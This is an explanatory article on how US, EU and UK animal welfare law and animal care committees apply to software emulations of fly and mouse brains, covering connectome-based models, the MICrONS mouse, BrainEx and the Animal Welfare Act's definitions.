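# Emulated animals under animal welfare law and animal care committees

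## What an emulated animal is and how animal research is reviewed

An emulated animal is software, built from measurements of real brains, that is meant to reproduce how a particular animal's nervous system works. Today's models are partial and mostly of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, though at least one company plans to model the mouse next. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a scientist generally needs approval from a committee or a government authority to experiment on living mice. Running a simulated mouse or fly requires no such approval, because the main animal research laws in all three places protect only certain kinds of biological animals and not programs, however accurate.

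The living animals used to create an emulation are a different case. A laboratory that records from a mouse's brain, kills the mouse and maps the brain's wiring is doing ordinary animal research, and it may need approval for all of that work even if the only product is software.

### From wiring map to running model

Emulation is a stricter term than simulation. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* defines an emulation as an artificial system that reproduces all the relevant behaviours of another system by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* illustrates the difference with weather and video games. A weather simulation approximates the atmosphere and becomes inaccurate when run too far ahead. A Nintendo 64 emulator recreates the logic of the console's hardware, so its games run on a laptop as they did on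 the console. An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original nervous system in structure, activity and behaviour. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail a brain emulation needs.

Emulating an animal starts with a connectome, a map made from a dead brain that shows which neurons connect and by how many synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes how laboratories make one. They stain the tissue with heavy metals, slice it very thinly and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the tracing by hand. For FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, the corrections took 33 person-years. FlyWire covers 139,255 neurons and fits in a table $A$, in which the entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$.

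A count of synapses doesn't show whether they push the receiving neuron towards firing (excitatory) or hold it back (inhibitory). That depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which modellers infer for each neuron. In the table, they mark excitatory connections with a plus sign and inhibitory ones with a minus sign.

Next the table needs neurons that do something. Most fly models use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which reduces a cell to one changing voltage. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage, and between signals it leaks back towards a resting level. When it crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike to all its targets and resets. In symbols:

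$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + g_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, and $\tau$ sets how fast that voltage leaks. The input $g_i$ jumps by $w A_{ij}$ shortly after neuron $j$ fires, then fades. The constant $w$ converts synapse counts into strengths.

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of this kind for the whole fly brain in 2024, and most later projects build on it. It is about as simple as such a model can be. Mineault explains that every neuron got the same threshold, time constant and delay, and that the modellers found a single value of $w$ for the entire brain by trial and error. The model's neurons therefore differ only in their connections. Even so, the model predicted which neurons respond to particular stimuli and identified pathways involved in feeding and grooming.

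That result holds for flies but may not carry over to mice. Fly brains are much alike from one fly to the next, and their wiring determines most of their function. In the mammalian cortex, Mineault notes, learning shapes much more of the function. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two cells but not the exact strength of each one, its delay, or the electrical properties of the cells on either side. The fly model works to some extent without this information, but a mouse model with the same gaps might work much less well.

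### Eon Systems' fly and its planned mouse

A brain model on its own has no body to move or surroundings to sense. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup in San Francisco, showed a video of a fly in a virtual sandpit. The fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae when dust gathers on them, then walks on and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal" and put its "behavior accuracy" at 91%, without saying how this was measured.

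Two days later came a much more careful technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain is Shiu's model, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly with 87 joints, which other researchers had modelled on an X-ray scan of a real one. Brain and body take turns in steps of 15 milliseconds:

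1. Something happens in the virtual world, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg excites taste neurons, and virtual dust excites touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through the connectome.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, steer. Another, oDN1, sets forward speed.
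4. Controllers in the body turn those commands into leg movements. The body moves, its senses change, and the loop starts again.

The walking in step 4 comes from controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies, not from the connectome. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, turn a command into coordinated steps. Eon's model contains none of these neurons. Its brain model selects a behaviour and its body model carries it out. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

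The company also lists other omissions. Learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the interface uses only a handful, and the engineers set by hand how strongly each of those moves the body. A separate model of the fly's visual system feeds activity into the brain, but for now this is "decorative" and has little effect on what the fly does. According to Andregg, the emulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

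Critics in the field accept nearly all of this as useful engineering but reject the word "uploaded". Their best point, made in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, is that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video, because the body can already walk and groom. Carboncopies Foundation goes further, arguing that even a random signal could pass for fly behaviour in a body like this. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in levels. That may be so, but the video cannot show which level this is. To find out, someone would have to compare activity inside the model with activity inside real flies, for instance in the ring of neurons that serves as the fly's compass.

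Such comparisons require living animals. The critics expect years of work with electrodes in single neurons and flies pinned under microscopes before anyone can emulate a fly properly. Making emulations more accurate will probably require more animal experiments for a good while, and committees review experiments of this kind on mice.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports a target of 70 million neurons within two years, or by early 2028. That is 500 times the size of the fly model, but getting the data will probably be harder than running a model that large. Researchers can already run simplified models at the scale of a mammal's brain on supercomputers, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. They lack a wiring map of a whole mouse brain to put into these models. Schons,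 in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, that the imaging would cost $200–300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes running in parallel, and that human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software should greatly reduce the proofreading cost, but Eon raised only $3.5 million in the seed round in which Untapped Ventures invested.

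The largest piece of mouse brain mapped in this way so far is about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. In September 2026 the largest brain map by number of neurons was still a fly's, and Google's mapping team described mapping a portion of the mouse brain as a future project. The two-year target looks very ambitious. A larval zebrafish may well come first, since its brain is small enough to map whole and its body is transparent, so researchers can watch its neurons at work while it is alive. It is also a vertebrate, so it is much closer than a fly to the animals these laws protect.

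### The male fly connectome and the hobbyists

The fly map that held the record came out on 3 September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the product of a decade's work by Google and the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It covers the brain and central nervous system of one male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. Unlike the FlyWire map that Eon used, which stops at the neck, it includes the ventral nerve cord, so a modeller can now follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that move the legs.

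Anyone can download the map, and by the following Monday programmers had connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Gizmodo's *Google mapped a fruit fly's brain* (2026) describes the Doom project. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the buttons. Damage to the player triggers two dopamine cells, in the hope that the model will learn from it. In the Mario video, Mario jumps and keeps bumping into walls. Another hobbyist tried the table-tennis game Pong, and the model did not learn. In *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn't Learn*, Downes (2026) reports that hobbyist's explanation that a wiring diagram does not automatically provide a working circuit for a task the brain did not evolve to do.

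Some viewers found these demonstrations disturbing, and one suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. The demonstrations can't settle whether any emulation could suffer, but Mineault's technical case against treating them as emulations is strong. Most of those whose source code Mineault could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement through the connectome. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber has overlearned a single track, makes little use of what it sees, and fails on other tracks. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in two other kinds of project. Some train a flexible program on top of the connectome to choose the moves. Such a program can often find a usable pattern in almost any complex mix of signals, so a good score is weak evidence about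 the fly. Others adjust the strengths of the connections until the game goes well, so the strengths are no longer those measured in the animal.

The notes for *FlyJack*, a blackjack game built on the older FlyWire map, are unusually clear about which parts are real and which are not. They list the wiring and the spiking simulation as real, the leg gestures as scripted and the synapses as frozen. The game presents the cards to the model as smells, and each decision replays one of five stored simulations instead of running one live. Only the readout, which turns brain activity into a choice, was trained.

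At the other end is a home-built machine that its maker documents in *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026). It simulates all 166,700 neurons, takes its vision from a webcam, and uses the model's motor neurons to drive a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. This closes the loop between brain and body, though the neurons are as simple as those in Shiu's model and the body is nothing like a fly's. On a consumer graphics card it runs about one and a half times faster than real time. Animal research law usually applies through laboratories and grants, but a run, meaning one execution of an emulation from a given starting state, needs neither. Any rule for emulated animals would have to account for this.

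### What animal research review does

Review begins with the legal definition of a protected animal, which varies between laws. The two main sets of US rules are the Animal Welfare Act (AWA), a federal statute that the Department of Agriculture enforces, and the Public Health Service's animal care rules (the PHS Policy), which bind institutions that receive its research funding. The EU has Directive 2010/63/EU (the Directive), and the UK has the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (ASPA). A laboratory mouse can be protected under one set of US rules but not the other. None of the four covers insects, so the fly projects could go ahead without this kind of approval even while the flies were alive.

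Research on protected animals needs approval before it starts. In the United States, this comes from the research institution's own Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), whose members include a veterinarian and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. The researcher submits a written protocol that states the species, the number of animals and the reason for that number, the procedures, how the researchers will control pain, and how the animals will die. The committee can approve the protocol, demand changes or refuse it, and it can suspend work that departs from what it approved. In the EU, an authority in each member state evaluates and authorises projects. In the UK, the Home Office, a government ministry, licenses the project, the people who carry it out and the establishment where they work. EU and UK reviewers must also weigh the likely harm to the animals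 against the expected benefit.

Reviewers in all these systems draw on the three Rs, which the British scientists William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959. Replacement means not using animals where another method will do, reduction means using fewer, and refinement means causing them less suffering.

The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex shows how a committee would apply the three Rs. Before taking the tissue, scientists recorded the activity of 76,000 cells in the visual cortex of a living mouse while it watched video clips, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A committee reviewing such a plan would first ask about replacement, which here means whether existing recordings or a computer model could answer the question. Then it would ask whether one mouse could supply both the recordings and the wiring map, as this one did,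 and how the team would handle surgery, anaesthesia, restraint during the clips, and killing. It would have no reason to ask what happens afterwards to a model built from the data, because the three Rs treat computer models as something to use in place of an animal.

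## Which steps of an emulation project already need approval

Animal research approval covers what people do to living animals, so a step in an emulation project needs approval if it uses a living animal that the law protects. These steps include breeding the animals, operating on them, recording from their brains and killing them. Researchers then work with dead tissue when they remove the brain, slice it and photograph the slices. Fitting a model to the data and running it use no animals, and someone else may have published the data years earlier.

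Few projects include every step. A company can begin with a downloaded wiring map, and a laboratory that makes such maps may never build a model.

### The MICrONS mice

The cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with 76,000 recorded neurons and half a billion synapses, came from the MICrONS project. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods in enough detail to follow one animal from its birth to the finished dataset.

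The mouse was a male, born in December 2017 into a genetically modified line. Its excitatory neurons made a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, so researchers could watch their activity through a microscope. When the mouse was 64 days old, the team anaesthetised it for surgery, gave it a painkiller, removed about a square centimetre of skin from its scalp and cemented a steel washer to its skull to hold its head still. Then they drilled a hole 4 millimetres across over the visual cortex and sealed it with glass.

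Recording began eleven days later. The researchers fixed the mouse's head above a treadmill and showed it video clips while the microscope recorded through the window. The dataset draws on fourteen sessions of about 84 minutes each.

All this happened at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. Baylor then sent the mouse by overnight air freight to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where staff killed it 23 days after the surgery by pumping fixative through its heart. They cut the block of cortex into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and five electron microscopes photographed nearly all of them over six months. Princeton University aligned the images and used software to trace the cells.

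Baylor's IACUC approved the procedures at Baylor, and the Allen Institute's IACUC oversaw the institute's part of the work. Both committees had procedures to review because their institutions handled a living mouse, whereas Princeton received only images.

The data come from this one mouse, but a committee would count all 31 mice that had the surgery, 12 female and 19 male. The researchers shortlisted eight and sliced one. They chose partly on how well the animals recovered and how clearly the window showed the right areas, and partly on how well the tissue block came out and took the stain, which they could judge only after killing the animal. A committee asking about reduction would want to know how many spare animals a plan like this needs, and anyone proposing a larger map should expect the question.

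The project also produced a software model of the mouse's neural responses. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a neural network trained on the mouse's recorded responses to video, which predicts how its neurons would respond to new videos. Bae and colleagues call the result a "digital twin". It learns from activity and does not recreate the wiring, so it isn't an emulation in the strict sense, but here too some steps need approval and others don't. Fitting and running the model used no animals. However, the researchers first trained the general model on recordings from several other mice and later tested its predictions in living mice, and making such recordings and running such tests does need approval. Checking an emulated mouse against real ones would need it too.

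### A fly project that uses no flies

A project built on a published fly connectome needs none of these approvals. The rules don't cover insects, but the modellers would need no approval even if the law protected flies, because they work from a downloaded table and never handle an animal. Likewise, a hobbyist can download the MICrONS data for free and build a model from them without committee approval, although 31 mice had surgery to produce the data.

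Mouse projects probably can't rely on old data to the same extent. Fly brains are alike enough that researchers can usually apply a map of one fly to others. Bae and colleagues explain that a single cell type in a mammal's brain includes a huge number of cells, which generally respond to different things. That is why the MICrONS team recorded from and mapped the same brain. An accurate mouse emulation may well need recordings from the same animal whose brain is imaged with the electron microscope, and those recordings need approval.

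### Killing an animal only for its tissue

A project that needs only a wiring map can leave out the surgery and the recordings. It still has to kill a mouse, and the US and European rules on killing differ.

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) requires authorisation for projects that involve a "procedure", meaning a use of an animal that may cause it at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as a skilfully inserted needle. Article 3(1) excludes "the killing of animals solely for the use of their organs or tissues" from this definition. A laboratory that breeds an ordinary mouse, kills it and maps its brain therefore needs no project authorisation.

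The Directive still gives the mouse some protection, because it covers animals bred specifically for their tissue until they die. Under Article 6, a competent person must do the killing, on the premises of a breeder, supplier or user, with as little pain as possible and by a method listed for the species, unless the authority grants an exemption. Breeding a genetically modified line can also count as a procedure if the animals are liable to suffer. Mice modified only so that their neurons glow may not meet that threshold.

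The exclusion may be of limited use for brain mapping. Electron microscopy needs well-preserved tissue, so the Allen Institute pumped fixative through the animal's heart. Laboratories normally do this by opening the chest of a deeply anaesthetised animal while its heart is still beating, which is hard to describe as only killing. A European laboratory planning to do this should ask its authority first. UK law is clearer. Killing a mouse at a licensed establishment is not a regulated procedure if the method is listed in Schedule 1 to ASPA, such as an overdose of anaesthetic. Pumping in fixative is not a listed method, so killing a mouse that way for science at a licensed establishment is a regulated procedure.

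In the United States, a project that kills animals for their tissue needs review. *Optimal Animal Use*, a column that Silverman coordinated, discusses a hypothetical university that lets researchers take organs from animals killed in other studies without a full protocol. A new veterinarian objects that the AWA's definition of an animal includes dead ones. Responding for their agencies, Nelson Garnett of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Ron DeHaven of the Department of Agriculture said the veterinarian was only partly right. The Act defines a research facility as one that uses or intends to use live animals, so its review requirements ordinarily don't apply to dead ones. They warned against using this exemption to get around the rules. It doesn't cover proposals to kill animals for their tissue or to do something to them beforehand for the sake of the project.

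The NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW), which oversees the PHS Policy, gives the same two exceptions in its answers to common questions, *PHS Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2006). If either applies, the IACUC must approve the work in advance. Universities have written this into their own rules, as Boston University's *Postmortem Tissue Collection (IACUC)* shows. The guidance is old but appears to stand. When OLAW proposed a list of exempt activities in 2023, COGR (2023), an association of research universities, objected that it mostly repeated the existing answers, including the one on dead animals. The University of California's *NIH Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) Notices*, which runs to December 2025, lists no final version.

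Whether these steps need approval depends on who pays for them. According to the National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021), the AWA applies regardless of funding source but excludes mice bred for the laboratory. The PHS Policy does cover these mice, because it applies to live vertebrates "used or intended for use in research" (NIH, *Notice of an Update to the OLAW Guidance Disclaimer*, 2025), but only in work that the Public Health Service conducts or supports. A company that pays for its own mouse experiments may therefore have no federal duty to submit them to an IACUC. If it hires a university to run them, they could still go through IACUC review, since many institutions send all their animal work to the committee regardless of funding.

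If a laboratory with PHS funding asks a supplier to operate on animals to its specification, OLAW counts the surgery as part of the funded project, and an IACUC must still approve it.

Tissue from an animal that died for some other reason needs no review, and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic encourage its use because it means killing fewer animals. Researchers routinely work this way. *Quantification of cooling effects on basic tissue measurements*, a study of 36 pig heads from a commercial slaughterhouse, had no protocol because its researchers handled no live animals. An emulation team could likewise use a mouse brain left over from another laboratory's experiment without review. But if the team asked that laboratory to record from the mouse while it was alive, the recording would be work on a living animal for the team's own project, and the exemption would no longer apply.

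### BrainEx and the pigs that were already dead

The exemption for dead animals assumes that a dead brain stays dead. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem* (Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues, 2019) showed that this is not entirely true. The team, based at Yale, used the brains of pigs that slaughterhouses had killed for food. Four hours after death, they connected each brain to BrainEx, a system of pumps and filters that circulated an oxygen-carrying solution containing protective drugs, and ran the system at body temperature for six hours. They used about 300 brains to develop the method and complete the study, and 32 of these received the final treatment.

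Circulation returned, even in the smallest vessels. Arteries widened in response to a drug, immune cells in the brain reacted to a bacterial molecule, and the brains consumed oxygen and glucose. Neurons in slices later cut from the hippocampus could still fire. Brains that were left untreated or given a plain solution for the same ten hours deteriorated badly. But electrodes on the surface of the treated brains detected no organised brain-wide activity, the kind that goes with awareness.

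Yale's IACUC decided it did not need to oversee the project because it used no live animals. Farahany, Greely and Giattino, in *Part-Revived Pig Brains Raise Slew of Ethical Quandaries*, add that animal welfare law exempts livestock, and expect that EU regulators would almost certainly have reached the same decision. They are probably right about the EU, but the livestock exemption can't be the reason there. The Directive excludes non-experimental farming practices, but it fully protects live pigs in laboratory experiments. The brains fell outside the rules because the pigs were already dead and nobody had killed them for the study. If the team had used PHS money to have pigs killed for the study, it would have needed IACUC approval, even though the six hours on the pumps would have been the same.

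The researchers took more care than the rules required. They monitored each brain's electrical activity throughout and were ready to give an anaesthetic, cool the brain, or both if organised activity appeared. They also consulted bioethicists and the NIH's neuroethics advisers. The solution contained drugs that dampen neural activity, including the anti-seizure medicine lamotrigine, according to PBS's *Scientists Partially Restore Function in Dead Pigs' Brains*.

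Those drugs make the flat recordings harder to interpret because they may have suppressed activity that the brain could otherwise have recovered, as Vrselja and colleagues acknowledge. Preparing the slices washed the drugs out, which may be why neurons fired in the slices while recordings from the whole brain stayed flat.

Farahany and colleagues called for new guidelines to address several issues. They wanted better tests for signs of consciousness, because a brain under general anaesthesia still produces electrical activity, so simply recording activity can't establish that a brain is conscious. They asked which species researchers should use, and urged caution with pigs, dogs and primates. They doubted that activity-blocking drugs were a sufficient safeguard, thought anaesthetics should be mandatory in follow-up studies for the time being, and asked how long researchers should run such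 a system. They suggested as a model the 2005 US guidelines on human embryonic stem cells, which research institutions widely follow even though they are not binding.

*Animals in Moral Limbo* is harsher, calling the case a "troubling research loophole", accusing the scientists of sidestepping federal rules, and arguing for protecting animals after death. The accusation seems unfair, because the team took its plans to the committee and was told that no oversight applied. But the loophole is real, and Vrselja and colleagues saw part of it themselves. They think any experiment that deliberately keeps organised activity going in such a brain should face more extensive ethical review. Later researchers have moved closer to such an experiment. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes a similar set-up with a liver added to the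 circuit, partly to preserve electrical activity in the cortex.

BrainEx is a useful precedent for emulated animals because it concerned a brain that might regain some function after the rules had stopped applying to it. Its main safeguard, a promise to shut down organised brain activity, is much harder to copy. The Yale team could make that promise because none of its research questions depended on such activity. An emulation is built to produce organised activity, so the people running one would need some other rule for when to stop.

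### Checklist for a mouse project

The US column applies to projects with Public Health Service (PHS) funding. "Project approval" means authorisation by the national authority in the EU and a Home Office licence in the UK.

| Step | Living animal? | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding the mice | Yes | IACUC approval | Project approval if the line is liable to suffer |
| Surgery | Yes | IACUC approval | Project approval |
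| Recording from the living brain | Yes | IACUC approval | Project approval |
| Killing after surgery or recording | Yes | Under the same IACUC approval | Under the same project approval |
| Killing only for tissue | Yes | IACUC approval | No project approval if the method is a listed one, but rules on killing apply |
| **Approval stops here** | | | |
| Removing and slicing the brain | No | None further | None further |
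| Using tissue from an animal that died for another reason | No | None | None |
| Reusing published data | No | None | None |
| Fitting the model | No | None | None |
| Running the model | No | None | None |
| **Approval starts again** | | | |
| Testing the model against new recordings from mice | Yes | IACUC approval | Project approval |

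## How US law defines a protected animal

None of the definitions of "animal" in US research rules covers software. The main definitions are in the Animal Welfare Act, its regulations, the PHS Policy and the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the manual that committees use as their standard. Nearly all of their wording shows that the drafters had organisms in mind. State cruelty laws are worded more broadly, but they almost certainly don't cover emulations either.

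### The Animal Welfare Act, phrase by phrase

The Animal Welfare Act (7 U.S.C. § 2132(g)) defines "animal" as any "live or dead" dog, cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster or rabbit, and "such other warm-blooded animal, as the Secretary may determine is being used" for research, testing, experimentation or exhibition, or as a pet. It excludes birds, rats (genus *Rattus*) and mice (genus *Mus*) bred for research, horses not used in research, and farm animals used for food, fibre or agricultural studies.

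The Department of Agriculture's regulation, *Definition of Terms* (9 CFR 1.1), is almost identical, with one difference that matters for emulations. It leaves out the words about the Secretary's determination and covers any other warm-blooded animal used for the listed purposes. The department introduced standards for birds in 2023, but birds bred for research remain excluded, according to the Merck Veterinary Manual's *Regulatory Requirements Regarding Use of Laboratory Animals*.

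The Act covers dead animals as well as live ones, though people often claim that it covers only live ones. The original 1966 law, which Congress passed largely to stop dealers selling stolen pets to laboratories, did cover only live animals. Robertson, in *The Pig-Brain-Sized Loophole in Neuroscience Research*, quotes its definition, which began with the word "live". Congress changed this to "live or dead" in 1970.

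The change mainly affects the animal trade. Dealers need a licence, and anyone who sells dead animals for research counts as a dealer. The regulation also covers sellers of organs, limbs, blood and "other parts", so a business that sells hamster brains to a mapping laboratory may well need a licence, but one that sells only electron microscope images of the brains does not, because an image is not part of an animal.

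The word "dead" does not cover software, for much the same reason. A dead hamster is the body of a hamster that used to be alive. Slices of its brain are remains of that body, but a model fitted to images of the slices is not. Someone who believes that uploading preserves the individual might reply that the emulation is the dead animal in a new form. Even if a court agreed, an advocate seeking committee review would still have to show that the emulation is alive, because the duty of review falls only on facilities that use or intend to use *live* animals.

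The Act doesn't define "hamster" or "dog", and the regulation gives undefined words their ordinary dictionary meaning, which for "hamster" is a kind of rodent. Nobody thinks the Act covers toy hamsters, though people call them hamsters too. Mice and flies are not on the Act's list of named species, so a simulated mouse or fly could qualify only as some other warm-blooded animal.

Flies fail the **"warm-blooded"** test even when they are alive. A simulated mouse has no blood or body temperature. A very detailed emulation might include the brain cells that regulate temperature and a virtual body set to 37°C, but nothing would actually be warm. The word "animal" is a larger obstacle, because "warm-blooded" only narrows the class of animals, and in ordinary usage an animal is a living organism.

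**The exclusion of laboratory mice.** Even if a court accepted that an emulated mouse was a warm-blooded animal, the Act might still not protect it, because it excludes mice of the genus *Mus* bred for research, the kind laboratories usually use. An advocate could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because nobody breeds a program. That is a fair reading of the words, but it would protect the copy and not the original mouse, and a court would probably try hard to avoid that result. The exclusion doesn't affect emulated hamsters, monkeys or deer mice, which belong to other genera, so their protection would depend on whether an emulation counts as an "animal".

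### The best argument for coverage

The best argument for covering emulated animals starts from the Act's purpose. A company might run a very high-fidelity emulated dog, with good evidence that it is sentient, and put it through simulated injuries thousands of times. Congress passed the Act to ensure humane treatment of animals in laboratories. In 1970 it extended protection from a short list of species to warm-blooded animals generally, and in 1985 it told the department to set standards that minimise pain and distress. The regulation defines a procedure as painful if it would be likely to cause "more than slight or momentary pain or distress in a human being". On this view the Act exists to prevent suffering in laboratories, and the species list is only a means to that end. Congress also left the Secretary some discretion, perhaps because it knew it could not foresee every case.

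An old statute can apply to things its drafters never imagined. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a 1964 ban on sex discrimination in employment protects gay and transgender workers, whatever Congress expected at the time, because it found the statute's words broad enough to cover them. The argument for protecting emulations lacks that textual support, since a program is neither warm-blooded nor, in ordinary English, an animal.

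The Act's purpose is also narrower than the argument needs. The Act leaves out the mice and rats that laboratories use most, so it was not meant to protect everything that can suffer in a laboratory. Its standards are also written for animals with bodies. According to the regulation, they cover housing, handling, care, treatment, temperature and transportation, none of which means much for a program. When Congress amended the Act in 1985, it found that "methods of testing that do not use animals" were becoming faster, cheaper and more accurate for some purposes, and that more could be developed. Congress didn't mention computer models by name, but a simulated animal looks much more like one of those methods than an animal.

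The Secretary's discretion could not bring emulated animals under the Act. The phrase "as the Secretary may determine is being used" lets the Secretary determine whether a warm-blooded animal is in use for one of the listed purposes, but not what counts as an animal. Even on a looser reading, in which the Secretary chooses which further animals to protect, the choice is limited to warm-blooded ones. The Secretary could not add octopuses or zebrafish, and a program is further from the text than either. The regulation already covers every warm-blooded animal in use, apart from those the Act excludes, so the Secretary has little discretion left.

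### What *Loper Bright* changes

If the department had issued a rule before 2024 that "animal" includes a high-fidelity emulation of a warm-blooded species, its lawyers would have relied on *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). *Chevron* required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The lawyers would have argued that "animal" is ambiguous in borderline cases, but they would probably have lost because a court would have found the text clear.

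In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the statute was new. A rule covering emulations would have no such history, since it would depart from about sixty years of applying the Animal Welfare Act to biological animals.

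Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, including discretion to give meaning to a particular term. The department's lawyers would argue that the words about the Secretary do this. They may be right, but it would not help much, because the court would still decide the limits of that discretion, and here Congress limited it to warm-blooded animals.

The decision also applies when an agency refuses to act, so courts would not have to accept the department's view that emulations fall outside the Act. But such a case would be hard to bring. The Act gives private parties no right to sue, which Robertson counts among its main weaknesses. An advocacy group could petition for a rule and challenge a refusal, but it would have to show that the refusal harmed it, and courts rarely overturn an agency's decision not to make a rule. A company subject to a new rule could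 easily show harm. Litigation is therefore much more likely to strike down coverage of emulations than to create it.

### The 1985 health research law and the PHS Policy

The second set of federal rules applies to institutions that receive public research funding. The Public Health Service introduced its policy in 1973, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in the Health Research Extension Act of 1985. The Act requires guidelines on the proper care and treatment of animals in biomedical and behavioural research, including the use of painkillers, anaesthetics and euthanasia, and nursing after surgery. It also requires the funded institutions to have animal care committees.

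The Health Research Extension Act of 1985 does not define "animal", so the word has its ordinary meaning, which includes flies and octopuses but not programs. In its report on the legislation, the House committee expected standards of care to change as science advanced. This supports protecting more species, but only weakly supports protecting software, because the Act's provisions on anaesthetics and surgical care make sense only for animals with bodies.

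OLAW's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) sets the limit to vertebrates by defining an animal as any "live, vertebrate animal" used or intended for use in research, training, testing or related purposes. This definition is broader than the Animal Welfare Act's in that it includes laboratory mice and rats, as well as cold-blooded vertebrates such as fish, reptiles and amphibians. It is narrower in that it omits the Act's words "or dead". A simulated fly does not meet any of the terms "live", "vertebrate" and "animal". A simulated mouse might have a simulated spine, but it would still not be a live vertebrate.

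OLAW has read the phrase strictly even for living creatures. In its older answers to common questions, it acknowledges that a chick develops a backbone before hatching but applies the policy only after hatching. Under the same answers, the policy covers larval fish and amphibians. This matters for emulation because the larval zebrafish is a likely candidate for the next whole-brain emulation after the fly. A laboratory that used PHS money to record from live zebrafish larvae would need committee approval, although the Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover fish.

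NIH keeps firmly to the definition, as its treatment of cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses) shows. These animals have large nervous systems, and there is evidence that they feel pain, but they have no backbone. In 2023 NIH proposed guidance under which committees would review work on them. *NIH Holds Off on Final Welfare Guidance for Laboratory Cephalopods* (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026), published on an advocacy website, reports that NIH announced on 20 November 2026 that it would hold off on a final version. NIH is waiting for better evidence on standards of care and for the next edition of the *Guide*. Until then it encourages committees to review cephalopod studies but does not require them to. NIH won't read "vertebrate" to include an octopus, so it is not going to read the word to include a program.

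Unlike the Department of Agriculture, NIH and its parent department could change their definition of a protected animal without Congress, because the word "vertebrate" is in a policy, not a statute. Extending the policy to software would be harder, because the 1985 Act's guidelines concern "animals", and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself what that word means. But a funding agency can also attach conditions to its grants. NIH already requires institutions that take its money to follow its guidelines on recombinant DNA. A similar condition could require ethical review of certain emulations without classifying them as animals, though it would not bind a privately funded company such as Eon Systems.

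### The *Guide* and its next edition

The PHS Policy requires institutions to base their animal programmes on the National Academies' *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, now in its eighth edition (2011). The *Guide* generally defines laboratory animals as vertebrates produced for or used in research, testing or teaching. It gives no specific standards for invertebrates, but its general principles are meant to apply to them too. Unlike the PHS definition, this one omits the word "live", but the *Guide*'s chapters on cages, ventilation, veterinary care and surgery leave little doubt that it means biological animals.

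The *Guide* mentions computer models as an alternative to animals. The National Research Council's *Guidelines for the Care and Use of Mammals in Neuroscience and Behavioral Research* (2003) reproduces a list from the previous edition of the *Guide* of what to consider when reviewing a protocol. One item is whether a less invasive procedure, another species, a tissue culture or a "computer simulation" would do instead.

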